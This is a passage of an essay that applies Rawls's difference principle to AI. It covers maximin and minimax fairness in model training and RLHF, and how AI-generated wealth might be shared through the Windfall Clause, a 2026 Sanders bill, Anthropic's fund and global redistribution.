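Comparing rewards between groups is difficult because pairwise choices show how much a group prefers one response to another, but not how satisfied it is with either. Suppose the reward models score responses 1 and 2 at 2 and 5 for group A, and at 4 and 3 for group B. The responses' minimum scores are 2 and 3, so maximin selects response 2. Adding 10 to both of group A's scores changes none of its preferences, but the minimum scores become 4 and 3, so maximin selects response 1. A developer therefore needs a common scale for the groups, and the choice of scale can determine which group counts as worst-off. Rawls also needs comparisons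 between people, but he bases them on goods that others can observe.

Small groups also provide little data for learning their preferences. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF produced worse responses for a minority group as that group's share of the data fell. The paper proposes learning features shared by the groups' preferences, so that data from larger groups can improve the estimates for smaller ones.

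Training on the lowest group reward may not give the worst-served group the best result. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared ways of combining rewards from different groups, including taking the minimum and adjusting the groups' weights during training. In one comparison on a ranking task, the worst-served group had an alignment score of about 0.31 with adaptive weights and 0.28 with the minimum. Taking the minimum did slightly better on an index of equality between groups, at 0.99 against 0.97. Adaptive weights are therefore the better choice here for raising the lowest position, although their formula looks less like maximin.

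### What does the loss measure?

The group with the highest loss on a single task may not be the least advantaged in Rawls's sense. A speech recogniser, for example, might perform worst for well-paid professionals with a particular accent. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) argues that Rawls is concerned with people's overall level of advantage, and that he did not mean the difference principle to govern every algorithmic decision.

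A lower loss does not always help the person the prediction is about. A speaker benefits when a speech recogniser makes fewer mistakes, but a bank that gets better at predicting which members of a poor group will default may refuse more of them loans. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* distinguishes the fairness of a prediction from the justice of the rule that uses it to allocate something. On that view, minimax fairness can improve the bank's predictions without making its lending just. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, partly because the high-loss minority it protects may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination. Even in the autocomplete study, loss and satisfaction diverged, apparently because the workers valued help with slang more than help with common words.

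Noisy data creates another problem for minimax. Suppose one group's recordings are so poor that no model can get its loss below 0.40, while a second group's loss could fall to 0.05. One available model has a loss of 0.40 for the first group and 0.35 for the second, and another has losses of 0.42 and 0.06. Minimax picks the first model, even though the other would lower the second group's loss by 0.29 and raise the first group's by only 0.02.

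*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) treats the choice of a model as a bargain between groups and compares minimax with other rules. One such rule, minimax regret, uses each group's regret, which is how far its loss is above the lowest it could have been. In the example, the highest regret is 0.30 under the first model and 0.02 under the second, so this rule picks the second. Another rule compares each group's improvement over a baseline with the largest improvement possible for that group. If both groups start from a loss of 0.50, the first model gives the second group only a third of its possible improvement, while the second model gives each group at least 80%.

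These rules avoid sacrificing one group because of noise in another group's data that no model can remove, much as Harsanyi wanted to avoid giving scarce medicine to a patient it could barely help. But they may also discount a real disadvantage. If a group's recordings are poor because its members can only afford cheap phones, its high loss partly reflects their poverty, and Rawls would not discount a disadvantage because it was hard to remove. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), by contrast, uses the noise in participants' data to identify the least advantaged. Under either approach, the loss alone does not show whether noise reflects social disadvantage.

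### Can the principle apply to a single system?

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that there is no clear boundary between technology and the institutions that make up Rawls's basic structure, though an autocomplete program is hardly part of that structure. Institutions combine people, rules and technology, and AI increasingly shapes how they operate. If a welfare agency uses AI to decide who receives support, for example, the system helps determine how the agency treats citizens. Gabriel concludes that AI used in such settings must be open to public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off.

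Bay (2023), in *Participation, prediction, and publicity*, distinguishes building Rawls's principles into an AI system from placing the system under laws and policies that follow them. Bay considers Gabriel's proposal consistent with Rawls because it concerns the institutions that govern AI. The proposal also has practical consequences, because a government that keeps an important algorithm secret prevents citizens from judging whether its use is justified. But Bay objects to using the difference principle for low-level decisions.

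The reach of Gabriel's argument depends on which organisations belong to the basic structure. Westerstrand (2024) explains in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* that some philosophers include only institutions with legal power to coerce, while others include any institution with profound effects on people's lives. Rawls's own remarks support both views. The welfare agency qualifies on either view, but a private technology company may qualify only on the second. Westerstrand applies the principles to every organisation that provides or deploys AI. This seems too broad if organisations are included because of their profound effects, since many AI products have only minor ones.

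Westerstrand also preserves Rawls's order of priority, so mass surveillance that violates basic liberties would be unacceptable even if it benefited the least advantaged. Minimax fairness contains no such limit. An agency could minimise the highest group loss of its facial-recognition system and still use the system to watch political opponents. Deciding whether the agency may use the system at all would require Rawls's other principles.

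### When separate systems add up

Gabriel's argument does not show that every system within an institution should follow maximin separately. In *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, Franke (2024) argues that each system can satisfy the difference principle even when society as a whole does not. Suppose two systems distribute benefits to the same two groups, and the benefits can be added together.

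| | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| First system | (3, 3) | (2, 9) |
| Second system | (3, 3) | (9, 2) |
| Total for each group | (6, 6) | (11, 11) |

Maximin and leximin both select the equal option in each system, because the worst-off group gets 3 under it and only 2 under the alternative. Each group gets 6 in total, although the two rejected options together would have given each group 11. Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, had already shown more generally that unfair distributions can cancel out, and that distributions that are fair separately can be unfair in combination.

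The example depends on different groups doing badly in different systems. If the second system's unequal option were also (2, 9), choosing both unequal options would leave the first group with 4, and local maximin would correctly give it 6 instead. More generally, if the same group is worst off under every option in every system, and no choice in one system affects the options in another, giving that group as much as possible in each system also maximises the lowest total. Supporters of minimax fairness can argue that they are worried about the same group losing repeatedly, since speech recognition, face recognition and video captioning have all served minorities badly. But they would need to show that the same people lose each time, and there is no common unit for adding up losses on such different tasks.

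*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to Franke, agrees that local applications are not enough. It suggests that taxing billionaires or a universal basic income might do more to reduce inequality. These measures are closer to Rawls's own use of the principle because they can account for what people receive from many institutions at once.

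### What can defenders still claim?

*MinMax fairness* (Barsotti and Koçer, 2022) presents the method as a solution to algorithmic bias grounded in Rawls's theory. The method is easier to defend under the more modest name "maxmin". Hertweck, Heitz and Loi use that name in other contexts because they regard the difference principle as maximin applied in a particular context and under particular conditions. Minimax fairness can be a reasonable rule for a service whose users benefit directly from greater accuracy. It helps the worst-served group without making everyone worse off for the sake of equality. Ordinary training isn't neutral either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors already applies an implicit rule for combining people's preferences.

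Without the rest of Rawls's theory, however, defenders need another reason to give the worst-served group absolute priority. Suppose the developer in the first example could also choose a model with a loss of 0.24 for both groups. Minimax ranks it above B, whose losses are 0.20 and 0.25. If the loss is the share of requests that fail, and a million users make one request each, choosing the new model over B prevents 1,000 failures in the minority and causes 36,000 more in the majority. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits such objections. Rawls could answer that taxes can share large gains with the worst-off, but a speech recogniser cannot transfer accuracy from one group to another after training.

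A developer could instead minimise average loss while keeping every group's loss below a ceiling. This is the counterpart of the floor constraint that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups chose. With a ceiling of 0.30, the rule would exclude A and select B, even with the new model available. The developer would still have to justify the ceiling's level.

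## What would the principle require of the wealth that AI creates?

Taxes, wages and ownership belong to the basic structure, so the difference principle applies more directly to AI's effects on the economy than to the training of a single model. Applying the principle to those effects means comparing an economic arrangement with every other feasible one, whereas the usual test is whether poor people will be better off with AI than without it.

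Suppose the worst-off group in some country could expect an income of 10 if nobody had developed AI. With AI and the country's present taxes, it can expect 11. Higher taxes on AI profits would raise that to 14, but still higher taxes would discourage so much investment that the group's income would fall to 9. The present taxes leave the group better off than it would be without AI, but they violate the difference principle because higher taxes would raise its income to 14. The highest taxes also violate the principle, even if they produce the most equal incomes.

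### Why total wages are a poor guide

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, model three possible paths for the economy up to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, which covers the work of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers.

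| Extreme scenario in 2030 | Difference from the path without AI |
|---|---|
| Total output | +32.4% |
| Total labour income | +0.5% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations | +33.6% |
| Total capital income | +81.4% |

Labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers instead of owners of capital, falls from 60% to 45.2%. But output rises from 100 to 132.4, so workers as a whole still earn about 60, as they would have without AI. Nearly all of the extra output goes to owners.

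Tabarrok (2026), an economist, argues in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* that a falling labour share may therefore call for little redistribution. His test is whether labour as a whole receives at least as much as it would have without AI. If labour would otherwise get 60% of output, the transfer it needs, as a share of output with AI, is

60% × (output without AI ÷ output with AI) − labour's share with AI.

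If the economy grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, output after ten years is 2.13 times what it would otherwise have been, so workers need only 28.2% of it to earn as much as they would have at 2% growth. If their share fell to 22.9%, a transfer of 5.3% of output would make up the difference. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) applies this reasoning to the extreme scenario, where labour's share is already about large enough without a transfer.

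The arithmetic is right, but a total does not measure how the least advantaged fare. In the extreme scenario, 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the income of the cognitive occupations would require a transfer of about 9% of GDP, which would be unprecedented as a response to new technology. Tabarrok accepts that totals hide differences among workers but finds this analysis too pessimistic. He argues that over ten years, many accountants would retire and young people would train as nurses instead. Governments could also shift taxes from wages to consumption, and US unemployment benefits did reach about 2.5% of GDP in 2020.

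The difference principle requires priority for the worst-off, not compensation for everyone who loses from AI. Suppose a manager's pay falls by 11.5%, from $150,000 to about $133,000, while a cleaner's rises by a third, from $30,000 to $40,000. Restoring the manager's salary would send money to someone who still earns more than three times as much as the cleaner. The principle gives priority to the cleaner, or to whichever group has even less. The model cannot identify the worst-off group because it assigns the same wage to everyone in the same set of occupations.

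The 81% rise in capital income suggests that the economy could afford to do more for the least advantaged, but a government could not simply take all of it. In this scenario, output rises partly because investment makes the capital stock 56% larger than it would otherwise have been. Someone who favours low taxes on capital can therefore use the difference principle to argue that investment will eventually raise the lowest incomes more than taxes would. That argument needs evidence about the lowest incomes, which forecasts of output or total wages do not provide.

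### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. A company would sign while such profits were still unlikely, so the promise would have a low expected cost. In return, the company might gain goodwill, recruit researchers more easily and face less risk of hostile regulation. The proposal defines a windfall as annual profits of at least 1% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had ever earned that much; Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output.

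The illustrative schedule works like income tax bands, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. The calculation below is for a firm whose profits equal 10% of world output.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate on this slice | Payment as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0% |
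| Total | | 1.809% |

The firm would give away 1.809% of world output, and its profits would be 10% of world output, so it would give away about 18% of its profits. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning put the payment at about 1.81% of profits, a tenth of the correct figure, apparently because they mistook the share of world output for the share of profits. O'Keefe and colleagues use a projection of $268 trillion for world output in 2060, in 2010 prices. At that level, the firm would pay about $4.8 trillion a year, or roughly $480 per person for ten billion people.

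Signing early is partly like choosing behind the veil of ignorance, since no company yet knows whether it will receive the windfall. But the companies know which of them are ahead. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company with better prospects might reasonably pledge less, because its promise has a higher expected cost.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave the use of the money open. The broadest aim they consider is to produce the most expected good per dollar, whereas the difference principle gives priority to the worst-off. A fund with a million dollars might be able to cure a thousand moderately poor people of a disease or slightly improve the lives of ten people who are poorer and much harder to reach. Curing the thousand could easily do more good per dollar. The two aims often agree, because a dollar usually helps a poor person more than a rich one, but they diverge when the worst-off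 are expensive to help. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention narrower aims, such as reducing unemployment caused by AI, and ask whether poorer countries should receive more.

The difference principle would also apply to the 82% of profits that the firm keeps. It would require raising the rate for as long as doing so left the worst-off with more. The schedule's 20% rate is instead set slightly below ordinary corporate tax rates so that a company that signed could still compete and invest.

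### Sharing ownership beforehand

Huang and Manning's main objection still holds after their figure is corrected. The clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated, and a company that earned a tenth of world output might be powerful enough to ignore its pledge. Governments might also break up or nationalise the company long before it grew that large. American authorities broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue had peaked at less than 2% of US GDP. Huang and Manning add that owners who no longer need many workers will have less reason to compromise with workers politically.

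They recommend predistribution, which means spreading ownership and opportunity so that less inequality arises in the first place. Their suggestions include wider ownership of AI companies, shared computing power, better internet access in poor regions, and applications that extend what workers can do instead of replacing them. They think redistribution may still be necessary as a complement.

The essay mentions Rawls only in its opening quotation, but its argument closely follows one of his. In the *Restatement*, Rawls rejects welfare-state capitalism, even with generous benefits, because it allows a small class to control the economy and, indirectly, much of political life. He thinks a just society would be either a liberal form of socialism or what he calls, following the economist James Meade, a property-owning democracy. A property-owning democracy spreads capital, education and skills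 widely at the beginning of each period, instead of mainly topping up low incomes at the end, so that citizens can deal with one another as equals. Wide ownership matters to the difference principle because income is only one of the primary goods, and ownership also affects people's powers and self-respect.

Advanced AI could undermine the half of this programme that relies on education and skills, because these protect people only while employers need human work. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a future in which AI outperforms people at every productive task, so many people are unemployable whatever they have studied. Retraining would then bring them no income, but part-ownership of AI companies still could.

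### Two proposals from 2026

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would require the largest AI companies to pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock into a public fund (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The threshold for the tax is $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions it judged harmful to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that about seven in ten Americans in a June survey favoured making AI companies transfer half their stock to such a fund.

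In October, Anthropic proposed a voluntary fund and committed 5% of its shares to it, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

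| | Windfall Clause | Sanders's bill | Anthropic's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | A rising share of very large profits | Half of the company's stock, once | 5% of the company's stock, possibly more later |
| Compulsory? | Only for companies that sign | Yes | No |
| Who controls the money | Undecided | A public commission | A company that Anthropic owns |
| Who benefits | People worldwide, by default | Everyone in America | Undecided |

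Sanders argues in his announcement, without invoking Rawls, that AI grew out of humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of millions of people, so the public should share in the proceeds. His argument depends on who contributed, whereas the difference principle would give the least advantaged a claim even if a handful of engineers had created AI unaided. The proposed payments would also go to everyone. At 5% a year, a $7 trillion fund would pay out $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. If the same money went only to the poorest fifth, each of them would get about five times as much. An equal payment might still serve the worst-off better in the long run if it attracted more lasting political support or spared them the stigma of a means test, but its supporters would have to show that.

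Anthropic, which went public in November, presents its fund as a way to pursue the company's mission. The fund might do a great deal for poor people, but a gift from a company does not meet Rawls's requirement, because the difference principle applies to the rules under which companies earn and keep their profits. The people who might benefit also have no formal say in how much the company gives. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that a separate trust elects four of the company's seven directors and shareholders elect the other three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the shareholder vote.

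Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and equity-sharing as options for governments if AI causes unprecedented unemployment. The difference principle would require shared ownership even while nearly everyone still had a job, if it would raise the expectations of the worst off.

### Do developers already own the wealth?

Compulsory schemes face an objection that voluntary ones avoid. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to what they make from resources they already own or have paid for, so wealth is not unowned and available for society to divide. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain becomes far richer than anyone else, but Nozick sees no injustice, because every fan paid freely. He argued that a government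 could preserve a particular distribution only by constantly interfering with such choices.

An AI company could describe itself in the same way, since it bought its chips, agreed wages with its staff and sold subscriptions to willing customers. Nozick would not object to the Windfall Clause, but he would see Sanders's tax as a seizure of property.

Rawls replies that people's entitlements depend on the rules under which they cooperate, including tax rules. If Chamberlain knows the tax rates in advance, he is entitled to what remains after tax, and nobody has interfered with his agreement with the fans. Rawls thinks such rules are needed to keep later bargains fair. The reply is more convincing for taxes on future profits than for a sudden transfer of half a company's stock, which existing investors had no reason to expect.

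Sanders appeals to collective knowledge to question whether AI companies paid for everything they used, an objection that matters within Nozick's own theory. Nozick thought a researcher who makes a new drug from widely available materials leaves nobody worse off by charging for it. A company might say the same about a model trained on public writing, since the writing is still there for others to use. But if the company violated authors' rights in acquiring the writing, Nozick's theory requires a remedy. He suggested that a rough rule might be to make the worst-off group as well off as possible when nobody can trace the history of past injustices. A follower of Nozick could therefore accept something close to the difference principle as a remedy for past wrongs.

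### May developers demand large rewards?

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher, thought Rawls allowed too much inequality. In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), he asked why the talented need high pay before they will do work that benefits the worst-off. Suppose AI developers will work hard only for enormous rewards. The worst-off group gets 12 if the developers receive those rewards, and 10 if they receive ordinary pay and do less. It would get 14 if the developers did the same hard work for ordinary pay, which they could do but refuse to. On the usual reading, the difference principle permits the rewards because 12 is more than 10.

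Cohen objects that the rewards are necessary only because the developers make them so. He compares their argument to a kidnapper telling a child's parents that children should be with their parents, so the parents should pay the ransom. The parents may have good reason to pay, but the kidnapper created that reason and cannot use it to justify the demand. Developers who sincerely accepted the difference principle would not hold out for more than they needed.

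The same question applies to investors. O'Keefe and colleagues describe how OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their stake. If nobody would have financed such risky research for less, the prospect of that return may have helped everyone. Cohen would ask whether the investors could have accepted a lower cap but preferred not to.

Rawls's defenders answer that the difference principle governs institutions, that citizens may pursue their own aims within just institutions, and that freedom of occupation takes priority over the principle. Cohen does not want to force anyone into a job, and he allows people some room for self-interest, but he thinks a person can be free to make a demand and still act unjustly in making it. He also rejects the restriction to institutions. He argues that a basic structure limited to coercive laws omits customs that affect people's lives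 just as deeply, while one that covers everything with such effects must include the habits and expectations that determine what talented people demand. The philosopher Andrew Williams replies that a principle of justice needs rules whose observance citizens can check, and nobody can easily tell whether a developer needs a reward or is just holding out for it.

The dispute matters less to legislators than to developers. A legislature that cannot change developers' attitudes has reason to choose 12 over 10 on either view, although Cohen would deny that the result was fully just. But if a founder defends an enormous reward by saying that the poor will otherwise suffer, that outcome depends on a choice the founder could make differently.

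### One society or the whole world?

Rawls meant the difference principle to apply within a single society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that richer societies must help those too poor or disorganised to sustain decent institutions, but only until they can manage their own affairs. He believed a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. If two countries start out equally rich, and one industrialises while the other prefers a more leisurely life, he saw no reason to tax the first indefinitely to benefit the second.

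Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), replied that trade and investment already join countries in a common system of cooperation, so the difference principle should apply to that system. In *Realizing Rawls* (1989), Thomas Pogge placed everyone in the world in one original position, arguing that people no more deserve their nationality than the class they are born into. Gabriel also interprets the principle globally in his 2020 paper when he considers who should benefit from AI.

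AI adds to the case for a global principle. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automation could stop poor countries from industrialising by offering cheap labour, as others have done. A country's poverty would then depend less on its own choices than Rawls assumed. His followers can still reply that no world government makes laws for everyone, and that trade does not create all the obligations that fellow citizens owe one another.

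The choice of scope changes who counts as least advantaged and how much they could receive. The $350 billion a year that Sanders would pay to Americans comes to a little over $40 for each person in the world. If it went only to the poorest tenth, each would get more than $400, which would raise the income of someone living on $3 a day by over a third. No single country can tax every AI company for this purpose, and governments spend most of their revenue on their own citizens. The Windfall Clause avoids that difficulty because a company can promise to share its profits with people in any country, but the clause covers only companies that sign.
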